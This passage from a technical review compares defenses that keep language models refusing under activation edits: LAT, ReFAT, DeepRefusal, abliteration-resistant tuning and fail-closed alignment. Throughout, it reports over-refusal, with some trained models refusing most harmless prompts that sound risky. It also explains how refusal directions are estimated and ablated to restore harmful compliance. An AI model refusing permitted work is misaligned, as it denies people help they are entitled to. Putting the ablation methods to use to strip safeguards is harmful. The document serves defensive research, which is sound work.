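LAT is best known as a defense against jailbreaks. Sheshadri and colleagues combined refusal training with perturbations of both the embeddings and the hidden layers. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this lowered the success rate of attacks that write the start of the answer from 48.8% to 6.8%, and of optimized text strings from 19.7% to 0.9%. Refusal training alone lowered these rates to 13.5% and 3.9%, so it accounted for much of the improvement. With the combined method, the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. In Llama-2-7B-chat, the combined method did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model.

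The trained Llama-3 model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, but results are worse on harder tests. Merzouk and colleagues retrained Qwen3-8B with targeted LAT and tested it on harmless prompts that sound harmful. The original model refused 53% of them, while the LAT model, at a checkpoint with very low attack success, refused 99%. A model can become very hard to jailbreak by refusing anything that looks suspicious. This alone would also tend to make a restoration edit larger, because the edit would have more refusal to overcome.

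None of the six attacks in Sheshadri and colleagues' jailbreak tests changes the model's activations directly. The results are good evidence that the model resists jailbreak prompts, but they don't show how large an edit to its activations must be to restore harmful behavior.

### Why the budget is not an edit norm

Training a model with a perturbation budget of 6 does not guarantee that restoring harmful behavior will take an edit longer than 6, even at the layers that the adversary perturbed.

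The adversary may miss shorter edits that work, because its search usually stops after 8 to 16 iterations with no guarantee of finding the worst perturbation. It may not even get near the limit on perturbation length. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which uses LAT as a baseline, sets this limit to 6 and runs 16 iterations with a learning rate of 0.001. Common optimizers such as Adam move each coordinate by roughly the learning rate at every iteration. If the search used one of these and started from zero in a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, the model would have trained against perturbations not much longer than 16 × 0.001 × √4,096, or about 1, despite the limit of 6.

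Training also covers only a sample of prompts, and lowering the average loss over them doesn't ensure that the model refuses every one. What the model learns may depend on accidental features of the sample. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that the harmful requests in standard training sets are mostly commands. A model trained with R2D2 refused a command to tell a story, but explained how to build a bomb when asked politely. Their own models showed the same tendency, though they refused far fewer harmless commands than the R2D2 model did.

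The resistance a model learns under perturbation can extend well beyond the training prompts. Merzouk and colleagues applied LAT to 66 short statements about personality, none of them harmful requests. The adversary pushed the model to agree with undesirable statements, such as one about insulting people, and the model learned to disagree. Qwen3-8B's attack success rate on harmful requests then fell to nearly zero, but the model also refused 66% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, up from 53%. Merzouk and colleagues did not test the model with ablation or similar edits, and how far resistance extends needs to be tested on the finished model.

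Latent adversarial training does not guarantee robustness to edits larger than its perturbation budget, which directional ablation can easily exceed. Ablation may also edit activations that the training adversary never perturbed. Sheshadri and colleagues' adversary perturbs four layers and only the prompt's tokens, whereas ablation usually applies at every layer and every token position, including those of the answer as the model generates it. Their training therefore does not cover even very small edits to the answer's tokens.

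Perturbation budgets are also hard to compare across papers. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) uses a budget of 0.05 and perturbs only the last 20 tokens of the prompt. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), which uses LAT to stop models from leaking private information, uses a budget of 2 and perturbs four layers. Merzouk and colleagues use a budget of 6 and perturb the embeddings and four layers. These budgets are raw lengths in different models, so an adversary with a budget of 6 is not necessarily 120 times as strong as one with a budget of 0.05. A budget can also apply to each token or to the whole prompt. If 30 tokens can each move by 6, the total perturbation can be up to √(30 × 6²), or about 33 units long.

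Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a perturbation is hard to interpret and to choose in a principled way. One reason is that activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a perturbation of a given size can be within the normal range in one direction and far outside it in another. They tried a normalized measure of distance and found no clear difference. In an experiment on removing knowledge, Sheshadri and colleagues rescaled the activations to vary equally in all directions before limiting the size of the perturbation. This made the removal less effective but did less damage to the model's general abilities.

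Researchers choose the perturbation budget by trying several values. Sheshadri and colleagues did this in all their experiments, looking for a good balance between robustness and ordinary performance. The chosen value therefore depends on how much perturbation a model can train against while remaining useful, and it may be unrelated to the size of the edit an attacker would use.

Measuring the size of the edit needed to restore harmful behavior requires attacking the finished model. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) searched for perturbations at a middle layer of each of three small safety-trained models, with a limit of about 6% of that model's typical activation length. These perturbations made Gemma 2 2B comply with 3% of harmful requests, Llama 3.2 3B with 9% and Qwen 2.5 3B with 48%. Random perturbations within the same limit served as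 a control.

Jiang and colleagues then trained a second version of each model to refuse normally but comply under a small perturbation. On harmful requests without a jailbreak, these versions were at least as safe as the originals. With the same limit on the perturbation's norm, the search now succeeded on 54%, 86% and 82% of requests, while random perturbations succeeded on at most 12%. Two models can therefore refuse equally often but differ greatly in the edit norm needed to restore compliance. The study did not test a model trained with LAT. Running the search at several limits, before and after LAT, would show directly whether the method raises that norm.

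### What happened to the refusal direction in Llama-2-7B

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) tested LAT against directional ablation. They compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one trained with perturbed embeddings, and one trained with perturbations to the residual stream at layer 4. They used Casper and colleagues' code and chose layer 4 because it had worked best in that group's experiments.

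For each version, they estimated a refusal direction as the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions, using 100 pairs and the last prompt token in layer 14 of 32. They then ablated either the model's own direction or one from a different version at every layer and token position, and counted how many of 520 harmful requests the model still refused.

| Model under attack | Refusals after ablating the original model's direction | The embedding-trained model's direction | The LAT model's direction |
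|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.38% | not reported | 10.77% |
| Embedding-trained | 24.04% | 38.08% | 13.65% |
| LAT | 25.77% | not reported | 16.92% |

When each model's own direction is removed, the LAT model does worst, refusing 16.92% of requests, compared with 20.38% for the original and 38.08% for the embedding-trained model. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 3 to 4 points on either side of each figure, so those for the LAT model and the original overlap. The experiment does not clearly show that LAT made the model easier to edit in this way, but it gives no sign that LAT protected it. The 21-point gap between the LAT model and the embedding-trained one is far too large to be due to sampling error.

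That advantage of the embedding-trained model mostly disappears when the ablated direction comes from another model. Ablating the LAT model's direction cut the embedding-trained model's refusals from 38.08% to 13.65%. Removing one direction was therefore enough to disable most of its refusals, but the difference in means from its own activations was a poor estimate of that direction. Embedding-space training had made the direction somewhat harder to find without raising the rank of the edit needed.

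When the original model's refusal direction is ablated from both models, the LAT model refuses 25.77% of requests and the original refuses 20.38%. A mismatch between directions could explain part of this difference, because further training can turn the refusal direction slightly, so that the original model's direction no longer fits. If the refusal signal lies along r, ablating a direction whose cosine similarity to r is c removes a share c² of the signal. At a similarity of 0.9, 19% of the signal remains, which might still trigger a refusal if the signal was strong.

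But the LAT model's direction works better on the original model than the original's own direction does, leaving 10.77% of refusals instead of 20.38%. A mismatch does not explain this, because it should make the LAT model's direction less effective there. The result suggests that the models share much of a refusal direction and that the LAT model's activations give a cleaner estimate of it, less mixed with differences in topic and phrasing between the two sets of prompts. Abbas and colleagues similarly suggest that training under perturbation gives the model a more comprehensive representation of refusal, which yields a more effective direction for editing.

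An attacker would use the best direction available, whatever model it came from, and in these tests that was always the LAT model's. The ranking changes when all three models are compared using that direction, with the original refusing 10.77% of requests, the embedding-trained model 13.65% and the LAT model 16.92%. The intervals for the original and LAT models just fail to overlap, so LAT may have brought a small real gain of about six percentage points. Abbas and colleagues call the evidence for improved robustness inconclusive. Removing this single direction left all three models refusing fewer than one in five requests.

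The activations show why a single direction remained so effective. Abbas and colleagues took the difference between the activations on each harmful prompt and its harmless partner, then used singular value decomposition to split these differences into perpendicular components.

| Model | First component's share of variance | Second component's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 4.8% | 54.2% |
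| Embedding-trained | 43.8% | 4.8% | 48.6% |
| LAT | about 54% | about 20% | about 74% |

Refusal became more concentrated after LAT, with about 74% of the variance in two components, although Abbas and colleagues had expected the perturbations to spread it over more directions. Most of the increase came from the second component, whose share rose by 15 percentage points, while the first component's rose by about 5. Removing both components might therefore have been even more effective against the LAT model, but they ablated only one direction at a time.

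If these shares refer to squared singular values, as is usual, the stable rank of the differences is 1 divided by the first component's share. That gives about 2.0 for the original model, 2.3 for the embedding-trained model and 1.9 for the LAT model. The models fall in the same order when ranked by how often they refuse after their own direction is ablated, which fits Labunets's finding that ablation has weaker effects when the stable rank is higher. Three versions of one model are too few to establish a relationship, and the embedding-trained model has a low refusal rate when the LAT model's direction is ablated, so a higher stable rank need not mean a higher edit rank.

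Abbas and colleagues also plotted the same models' activations along their two main axes of variation in layers 1, 2, 8 and 20. Harmful and harmless prompts were less clearly separated in the LAT model. This is weak evidence that LAT spread refusal out, because these axes need not carry refusal and ablation still worked. The researchers also checked whether LAT had moved refusal to other layers, and found that directions from layer 14 were still the most effective in all three versions. At layers 2 to 4 of the LAT model, ablation often produced invalid responses, so a low refusal rate there would not mean the model was complying.

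The paper's title sounds more favorable than these results are. The representation of refusal "improves" in that it becomes more compact and easier to identify, which helps someone who wants to remove it.

It is uncertain how far the result applies to LAT in general. It comes from one model, released in 2023, and from perturbations at a single layer. The perturbations entered the model ten layers before the layer where the refusal direction was most effective, so the adversary never acted directly on the activations that the editor later used. Casper and colleagues' method is also untargeted, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues' adversary pushes the model toward compliance and perturbs layers on both sides of layer 14. Training against that adversary might well produce a different refusal mechanism, although the targeted loss does not reward the model for adding a second refusal direction.

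## Training with the refusal direction removed

Directional ablation can change activations by more than any perturbation budget allows, so a more direct defense is to train the model to refuse with the refusal direction removed. The model then has to learn another way to refuse.

Yu and colleagues introduced this approach as refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT). Two later methods, DeepRefusal and abliteration-resistant tuning, change which direction training removes and where.

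### How ReFAT trains a model

Yu and colleagues fine-tune on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests paired with helpful answers. They add 150 harmless requests that sound risky, to discourage over-refusal. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Every four training steps, compute the difference in means at each layer from 32 harmful and 32 harmless training prompts.
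2. Draw a batch of harmful and harmless requests.
3. With probability 0.5, remove the current refusal direction from the activations on the harmful requests, in the last three-quarters of the layers.
4. Update the weights to make refusals more likely on the harmful requests and helpful answers more likely on the harmless ones.

The loss, averaged over the training examples, is

L = −p log P(refusal | harmful request, direction removed) − (1 − p) log P(refusal | harmful request) − log P(answer | harmless request)

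where p is the probability of removal. The first term trains the model to refuse without the direction, the second keeps it refusing when nobody has edited it, and the third preserves its usefulness. Yu and colleagues tried four values of p and found that 0.5 gave the best balance between safety with and without an attack. They also found that training for more than one pass through the data tended to make the models easier to attack.

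Training keeps re-estimating the refusal direction because it changes as the weights change. If training kept removing the original direction, the refusal signal could shift to a new one. Joad and colleagues' results suggest that 32 prompts of each kind are enough to estimate the direction in an ordinary model, but the estimates may become less reliable as training makes refusal depend less on a single direction.

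ReFAT takes little compute because it doesn't search for a perturbation. It runs 64 extra prompts every four steps, which averages 16 per step, or half of a batch of 32. Each step therefore takes 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, compared with one of each for ordinary fine-tuning. LAT and embedding perturbations take 11 of each, and R2D2 takes 2,566 forward passes and 6 backward passes. Counting both kinds of pass, ReFAT needs about 9 times fewer than LAT and about 1,000 times fewer than R2D2. Yu and colleagues give a factor of 1,700 for R2D2, which matches the ratio of forward passes alone.

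### Subtraction in training, ablation in testing

Yu and colleagues test the trained models with ablation, which resets the component along the refusal direction to its average on harmless prompts. Their training pseudocode instead subtracts the whole difference in means from each harmful activation.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, subtraction lowers every component along r by 5. A harmful prompt at 9 falls to 4, which is still above the toy model's threshold of 3, so the model can keep refusing it based on its component along r. The test edit would set that component to 1, so the training edit is weaker in this respect.

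It may also be too strong because subtractions add up across layers, as the residual stream carries each one forward. Repeated ablation doesn't add up this way, because each ablation after the first removes only what has been written along the direction since the last one. If no layer wrote anything new along r, subtraction would take a component of 6 to 1, then −4, then −9 over three layers, and ReFAT edits 25 of the 32 layers in Llama-3-8B. Ordinary prompts would rarely, if ever, produce such low values, and ReFAT never edits the harmless requests. A model could therefore do well in training by refusing whenever the component is abnormally low. This strategy would fail against the test edit, which gives the component a normal, harmless value.

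It is unclear whether Yu and colleagues trained exactly as the pseudocode describes. They write that, to save time, they left out the step that adds back the harmless average. That step is part of ablation, and subtraction doesn't need it because subtracting the difference in means already moves the average harmful activation to the harmless average. According to Brugere and colleagues, no public code is available to settle the question. In either case, the edit in training differs from the one in testing, so the test still measures some generalization.

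### Whether removal approximates the worst perturbation

Yu and colleagues justify skipping the search by arguing that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst perturbation an adversary could find. They took harmful requests that each model refused and perturbed the residual stream in 100 ways. One perturbation was the refusal direction, scaled to length one, and the other 99 were random vectors of the same length. They then ranked all 100 by their effect on how likely a refusal was relative to a compliant answer. Refusal directions from the last few layers ranked close to the worst. (The printed formula adds the direction, which should make refusal more likely, so the sign is presumably a slip.)

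This is a weak comparison. The effect of a small perturbation is roughly proportional to its component along the most damaging direction. Among 99 random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the largest component along any given direction would usually be about 0.04. A perturbation with only a tenth of the worst one's effect would therefore almost always do more damage than any of the 99. The experiment shows that the refusal direction is much more damaging than a typical random direction, but it could still be far from the worst. Comparing it with the result of a gradient search, like the one in LAT, would be a much better test.

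The evidence is stronger for a more modest claim, that removing the refusal direction imitates what jailbreaks do. Yu and colleagues took jailbreak prompts that had succeeded and reset the activations' component along the refusal direction to its average on the original harmful requests. All four kinds of jailbreak then became far less successful. The edit barely changed scores on general tests of knowledge and conversation, so the models weren't just refusing everything. These results give good reason to expect ReFAT to help against jailbreaks, but they don't show that other edits to the activations would work through the same direction.

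### Attack success after ReFAT

Yu and colleagues ablated the refusal direction in three models and measured the attack success rate on 400 harmful requests, averaged over three automated judges.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 53.3% | 85.6% | 92.8% |
| Refusal training alone | 50.8% | 70.0% | 44.2% |
| R2D2 | 43.9% | 44.6% | not tested |
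| Embedding perturbations | 36.5% | 67.2% | 64.4% |
| LAT | 45.0% | not tested | not tested |
| ReFAT | 10.4% | 21.1% | 18.8% |

ReFAT has the lowest rate in every column. Without an attack, the ReFAT models complied with 7.6%, 5.8% and 5.2% of the requests, so ablation added about 3 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and 14 or 15 for the other two. In Gemma-7B, ordinary refusal training on the same data accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement. ReFAT did little damage to the models' other abilities. Llama-3-8B's MMLU score fell from 65.9% to 65.2%, and the model still answered nearly all harmless requests that sound risky.

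The comparison with LAT is uneven. Yu and colleagues tested the Llama-3-8B model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released, which was trained on different data. ReFAT also had the advantage of training against almost the same edit as the test used. Neither method trained directly on jailbreak prompts, and their results on those prompts are closer. Optimized text strings succeeded on 13.3% of requests to the ReFAT model and 9.1% of requests to the LAT model. When a second language model kept rewriting the request, the rates were 11.5% for ReFAT and 20.7% for LAT.

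The ReFAT model's example answers suggest that ablation still affects it somewhat. When asked for help with identity theft under ablation, the original Llama-3-8B opened in a friendly tone and then gave instructions. The ReFAT model also opened playfully but then refused. The refusal direction apparently still influenced the first few words, while something else in the model produced the refusal.

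Some jailbreaks succeeded by changing the language or register of the answer. An optimized string made the ReFAT model comply in Italian in one case and in slang in another. Yu and colleagues had estimated the refusal direction from ordinary English instructions, and they suggest using more varied prompts. A direction estimated from one kind of text may miss part of what controls refusal in another.

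Other researchers have had trouble reproducing ReFAT's protection, and Brugere and colleagues' version gave little or none. One possible reason is that Yu and colleagues tested it against a fairly weak edit. Their edit used a separate direction at each layer, and their notation implies that it changed only the last token of the user's message, whereas Arditi and colleagues ablate one direction at every layer and token position. The undefended Llama-3-8B complied with only about half of the requests under Yu and colleagues' edit, while other tests of ablation on this model have produced much higher rates.

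### Moved, copied or rebuilt

Yu and colleagues do not say whether the direction they ablated came from the original model or the trained one. This affects what the results imply about edit rank, because there are several ways a model can keep refusing after its old direction is removed.

Suppose a model refuses if either of two coordinates exceeds 2. Before training, every harmful prompt sets the first coordinate to 10 and the second to 0, and harmless prompts set both to 0. Training with the first coordinate removed could produce any of the models in this table.

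| After training | Harmful activation | Ablating the old direction | Ablating a fresh difference in means | Directions to remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal moved | (0, 10) | still refuses | complies | 1 |
| Signal copied | (10, 10) | still refuses | complies | 1 |
| Signal rebuilt when missing | (10, 0), and a later layer writes 10 on the second coordinate if the first is 2 or less | still refuses | still refuses | 2 |

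If training has moved the refusal signal to a new direction, an editor only needs to estimate the direction again. Ablating one direction also removes a signal that has been copied to a second direction. Both coordinates rise together on every harmful prompt, so the new difference in means points diagonally between the two directions, and ablating it sets both coordinates to zero.

In the last model, the second signal appears only after the first is removed, so the difference in means from the unedited model points only along the first coordinate. Ablating that direction makes the later layer write the second signal, and the model still refuses. Ablating any other single direction also fails to stop the refusal, so the editor has to remove both signals, and the edit rank rises to two.

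Testing with the old direction does not distinguish these models, but testing with a newly computed direction separates the last one from the rest. Passing the second test does not prove that a model's edit rank has risen. A single direction might still be enough to restore harmful behavior, and the difference in means might be a poor estimate of that direction, as in the embedding-trained Llama-2 model that Abbas and colleagues tested.

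### DeepRefusal

In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present DeepRefusal, a method that uses a single direction chosen before training because adding it causes refusal and ablating it prevents refusal. They report results for both this direction and a new one.

Training ablates this direction at random layers and token positions, both in the residual stream and in the outputs of the attention and MLP modules. The procedure selects each layer with probability p, then each token position within a selected layer with the same probability. At Xie and colleagues' preferred value of p = 0.5, the edit affects a quarter of the positions in each layer on average. In a model with 32 layers, a given position has about a 1 in 10,000 chance (0.75³²) of being left unedited at every layer. Layers after an ablation can write a new refusal signal, and Xie and colleagues intend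 the model to learn to rebuild its refusal this way.

The loss function applies the edit to harmless requests too, so the model can't use the edit to tell that a request is harmful, as it can in ReFAT. Some training examples also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and the model must then switch to a refusal.

The table shows attack success rates under ablation for three of the models they trained.

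| Model and training | Old direction | Fresh direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, no further training | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, refusal training alone | 70.8% | 83.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, LAT | 87.5% | 91.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, DeepRefusal | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, no further training | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, refusal training alone | 20.7% | 73.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, DeepRefusal | 0.0% | 36.9% |
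| Gemma-7B, no further training | 78.9% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-7B, refusal training alone | 75.6% | 77.5% |
| Gemma-7B, DeepRefusal | 1.3% | 0.0% |

The Llama-2-7B results show that testing only with the old direction can overstate how well a defense works. After ordinary refusal training, removing the old direction yields an attack success rate of 20.7%, down from 90.4% before training. Removing the fresh direction raises it to 73.3%, so refusal had mostly moved to a different direction. DeepRefusal appears perfect against removal of the old direction, but removing one fresh direction restores compliance on more than a third of the requests.

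A fresh estimate of the direction is sometimes less effective than the old one. Xie and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B after training with circuit breakers, a method that disrupts the model's activations on harmful content. Attacks using the fresh direction succeeded on 1.2% of requests, compared with 48.0% for the old one. A fair test would therefore try both and report the higher rate.

DeepRefusal withstood both directions in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. For Llama-3-8B, Xie and colleagues also built refusal directions in three other ways, two based on Wollschläger and colleagues' work and one using a classifier that separates harmful from harmless activations. Attacks using these directions succeeded on 47% to 91% of requests to the original model and on at most 1.3% to the DeepRefusal model. These results make it less likely that the defense works only by spoiling the difference in means,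 and they are fairly good evidence that the edit rank rose in this model. They don't show by how much, because Xie and colleagues describe the tests as differing only in how they construct a direction, and do not report removing two or more directions together.

### How often to remove the direction

Xie and colleagues also varied p in Llama-3-8B. The results suggest that the refusal signal moves before it becomes harder to remove. The over-refusal figures come from 200 harmless prompts that sound harmful.

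| p | Share of positions edited in each layer | Success, old direction | Success, fresh direction | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

At p = 0.3, the old direction has lost most of its effect, but a fresh one works almost as well as it would in a model trained without removal. The edit rank is still one for nearly three-quarters of the requests. Success with a fresh direction is far lower at p = 0.5. Xie and colleagues did not test values in between, so it is unclear how sudden the change is.

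Over-refusal also rises with p, which complicates the explanation. When training removes the direction everywhere, the model has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones without its clearest signal, and it could learn to refuse any request it can't classify clearly. A model that refuses by default would keep refusing after the removal of almost any harmfulness signal, even if it had not built a second one. This could explain much of the protection at p = 1, where the model refuses half of the harmless prompts. It is less convincing at p = 0.5, where over-refusal is only 8.5 points higher than with no removal and attack success is more than 70 points lower.

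DeepRefusal also lowered Llama-3-8B's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, from 6.89 to 5.94, though the model's MMLU score hardly changed. Refusal training alone lowered the MT-Bench score to 6.27, so the fine-tuning data probably caused much of the loss. In Mistral-7B, requests disguised as programming tasks still succeeded 73.5% of the time after DeepRefusal, down from 86.5%. These disguises may not rely on suppressing the refusal direction that training removed.

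The method did better on harmful requests in Chinese, French, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam, reducing attack success in Llama-3-8B from between 20% and 29% to below 1%. These tests involved no edits to the activations, so they do not show whether ablation would work better in a language other than English.

### Fixed and re-estimated directions

DeepRefusal withstood attack better when Xie and colleagues trained it against a fixed refusal direction than when they kept re-estimating the direction during training, as Yu and colleagues do in ReFAT. This is surprising because training against a fixed direction leaves the model free to move its refusal signal. Attacks that removed a newly computed direction from Llama-3-8B succeeded on 0.2% of requests with the fixed-direction version and 75.8% with the re-estimated version. A version with a different direction at each layer did no better than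 the re-estimated one, at 77.4%.

They report that the re-estimated directions were unstable and often failed to control refusal. Training would then have removed vectors that the model didn't need for refusal, which does little to make it develop another basis for refusing. Removing a direction chosen in advance for its effect on refusal at least disables refusal at the start of training.

However, the experiment may not isolate this cause, because more than the choice of direction may have gone wrong. When the attacker wrote the start of the answer, the re-estimated version also complied with 76.2% of requests, while the standard version and the one with a direction for each layer both complied with 0.4%. The version trained without harmful openings complied at a similar rate, 83.7%, which suggests that the re-estimated run either lacked training examples with harmful openings or failed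 to learn from them.

### Abliteration-resistant tuning

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, simulate the edit on the model's weights instead of its activations. Their defense, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), estimates a refusal direction at every layer and tries removing each one from that layer's weights. It keeps the edit that makes harmful text most likely. Training then adjusts the original weights so that the edited model gets worse at producing harmful text. ART chooses the layer again every 10 steps.

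ART minimizes

L_edited = −log(CE + ε)

where CE is the edited model's cross-entropy on harmful text, a measure of how badly it predicts that text, and ε is a small constant. A higher CE gives a lower loss. The logarithm weakens the pressure as the model gets worse, so that raising CE from 4 to 5 gains much less than raising it from 1 to 2. A second term trains the unedited model to predict safe text. To save computation, ART calculates the gradient at the edited weights and applies it directly to the original ones, ignoring the fact that a change to the weights would also change the refusal direction.

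Unlike the objectives of ReFAT and DeepRefusal, this objective does not require the edited model to refuse. A refusal, an evasive reply or nonsense would all satisfy it. In principle, ART could also weaken the model's ability to produce harmful text, instead of only adding another mechanism that triggers refusal.

Kuo and colleagues tested the trained models with newly computed refusal directions. ART reduced attack success from 93% to 49% in Gemma-3-1B and from 99% to 65% in Llama-3.1-8B, but it also raised Gemma's refusals of ordinary harmless instructions from 0% to 11%. ART did not protect against harmful fine-tuning, in which an attacker trains the model further on data that includes harmful answers. That attack succeeded on 76.6% of requests to the original Llama model and 76.8% after ART, so fine-tuning easily restored whatever ability ART had weakened.

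Combining ART with other defenses gave mixed results. Ablation attacks succeeded 83% of the time on the Llama model trained with TAR, which teaches a model to stay safe after simulated harmful fine-tuning. Adding ART lowered this to 67%, about the same as ART alone. But the combination also lowered the success rate of harmful fine-tuning to 43%.

The remaining success rates under ablation are high partly because Kuo and colleagues used a demanding measure. They edited one layer at a time, tried many such edits, and counted a request as a success if any of the edited models complied. Different requests may have needed edits at different layers, so no single edited model necessarily complied with 65% of them. ReFAT and DeepRefusal were not tested this way, so their lower rates do not by themselves show that they are better defenses. Kuo and colleagues also deliberately kept ART's training light,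 with 200 steps for Gemma and 1,000 for Llama, and they expect that more data and more frequent updates to the simulated edit could make ART stronger.

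## Building backup refusal directions by repeated removal

DeepRefusal trains a model to refuse without one direction, but the model may then come to depend on another. Each time the model learns a new way to refuse, fail-closed alignment looks for the direction behind it and removes that direction too. Coalson and Hong proposed the method to fix the fail-open refusal they had found in ordinary models. In engineering, a fail-closed system goes to its safe state when a part breaks, like a door that stays locked during a power cut. A fail-closed model would keep refusing as long as any one of its refusal directions still worked. A restoration edit would then have to remove all of them, so fail-closed alignment is the most direct attempt so far to raise the edit rank.

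### How a round of training works

Training runs for ten rounds, and round k has three steps:

1. Find a direction r_k that controls refusal in the current model.
2. Remove the span of r_1 to r_k, meaning every combination of the directions found so far, from the activations on harmful requests. This applies at every layer and token position.
3. Train the model to refuse those requests anyway, and to keep answering harmless ones as the original model would.

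The first step uses the gradient search that Wollschläger and colleagues developed, starting from the difference in means. The removal in the second step is

h' = h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are an orthonormal basis of the span, that is, vectors of length one at right angles to each other that span the same space as r_1 to r_k. Qᵀh gives the component of h along each basis vector, and multiplying by Q turns those components back into the part of h that lies in the span. With a single direction, this is ordinary directional ablation.

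The orthonormal basis is necessary because the directions found in training are not usually at right angles. Suppose r_1 = (1, 0, 0), r_2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (6, 3, 2). Ablating r_1 from h gives (0, 3, 2). Ablating r_2 from the result gives (−1.44, 1.08, 2), which has a component along r_1 again. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are an orthonormal basis of the same span, and ablating both from h leaves (0, 0, 2), which has no component along r_1 or r_2.

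The third step minimizes two losses. For a harmful request x with refusal y, whose tokens are y_1, y_2 and so on, the safety loss is

L_safe = −Σ_t log P(y_t | x, y_<t, span removed)

where y_<t stands for the tokens before y_t. For a harmless request x with a helpful answer y, the utility loss is

L_utility = Σ_t KL( P_original(· | x, y_<t) ‖ P_current(· | x, y_<t) )

which grows as the model's predictions drift away from the original model's. Training minimizes L_safe + λ L_utility, with λ = 1. The second term matters a great deal. When Coalson and Hong set λ to zero for Gemma 2 2B, the model complied with only 40.8% of harmless requests, compared with 94.5% at λ = 2.

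The training data consist of 5,000 harmful requests and 4,700 harmless ones, including 200 that sound harmful. The original model writes all the answers. Training Gemma 2 2B on its own answers cut jailbreak success by 47% relative to training on ready-made answers, perhaps because ready-made answers also teach the model a new style. Each weight update takes about two forward and two backward passes, far fewer than with LAT.

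Each round has to keep the earlier directions removed. Suppose refusal depends on direction A, and removing A shifts it to direction B. If the next round removed only B, the model could go back to A, and many rounds of training might leave it alternating between the two. Removing A and B together prevents this. Jailbreak success in Gemma 2 2B was 80% lower with joint removal than with removal of only the latest direction.

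The procedure resembles INLP, an older method for erasing a concept from a model's activations. As Brugere and colleagues describe it, INLP repeatedly trains a linear classifier to detect the concept and removes the direction that the classifier uses. Applying INLP to refusal would also erase the refusal behavior. Fail-closed alignment avoids this by retraining the model after each removal, so that it learns to refuse using a different direction.

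On Gemma 2 2B, average jailbreak success fell from 54.8% to 1.2% over the ten rounds, with little improvement after the seventh.

### Removing the ten training directions

Coalson and Hong tested the redundancy on Llama-3-8B. They removed r_1 from the trained model, then r_1 and r_2 together, and so on up to all ten, and measured compliance with 200 harmful requests each time. The attack success rate rose only from 0% to 1%. They ran the same test on the variant trained with only the latest direction removed, using that variant's own ten directions, and the rate rose steadily from 0% to 97%.

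The experiment doesn't show that the fail-closed model's edit rank is above ten. Removing all ten directions recreates the last training round, which trained the model to refuse with exactly that span missing. The variant never trained with more than one direction missing, so some of the gap between 1% and 97% reflects how closely the test matched each model's training.

A model can also keep refusing after ten directions are removed and still have an edit rank of one. Suppose training had copied the refusal signal to eleven directions that rise and fall together, like the two copies described for ReFAT. Removing ten of them would leave the eleventh copy, but ablating a single diagonal direction would remove all eleven. Continued refusal after ten removals therefore shows that some refusal signal lies outside the span of those ten directions, but not that an editor has to remove more than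 one direction.

As in ReFAT, training edits activations only on harmful requests, so the model could also have learned to detect the edit and refuse everything whenever the ten directions are removed. This is less likely than with ReFAT's repeated subtraction, because harmless prompts already have components close to zero along these directions, so an exact zero is only a weak sign of the edit. Removing the directions on harmless requests too, and checking whether the model still answers them, would show whether it learned this.

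### Adding single directions back

Later rounds of training remove the span of the earlier refusal directions from the activations, so the model's activity along those directions doesn't affect the safety loss. The loss therefore gives no incentive to keep or erase the earlier refusal signals, and they could fade as the weights change. To test for this, Coalson and Hong added each direction to the finished models' activations on harmless requests and counted how often the models still complied. They also compared how active each direction was on harmful and harmless prompts.

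| Model | Directions that cut compliance below 80% | Below 50% | Below 10% | Directions significantly more active on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5 of 10 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6 of 10 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4 of 10 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

Several directions can thus induce refusal alone, though only two or three per model do so reliably. This tests sufficiency and reveals little about edit rank. Joad and colleagues found that ordinary models pass the test too. The weaker variant of Llama-3-8B, which complied with 97% of harmful requests after the removals, also had five directions that cut compliance below 80%, although only one cut it below 10%.

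### The inactive directions

In Llama-3-8B, the first five of the ten directions are more active on harmful prompts than the last five. The first five have an average cosine similarity of 0.07 to 0.08 with the activations, close to the 0.10 of the original model's refusal direction, while the last five have a similarity of about zero. Eight of the ten directions are more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, so at least three of the last five must be too, though only slightly.

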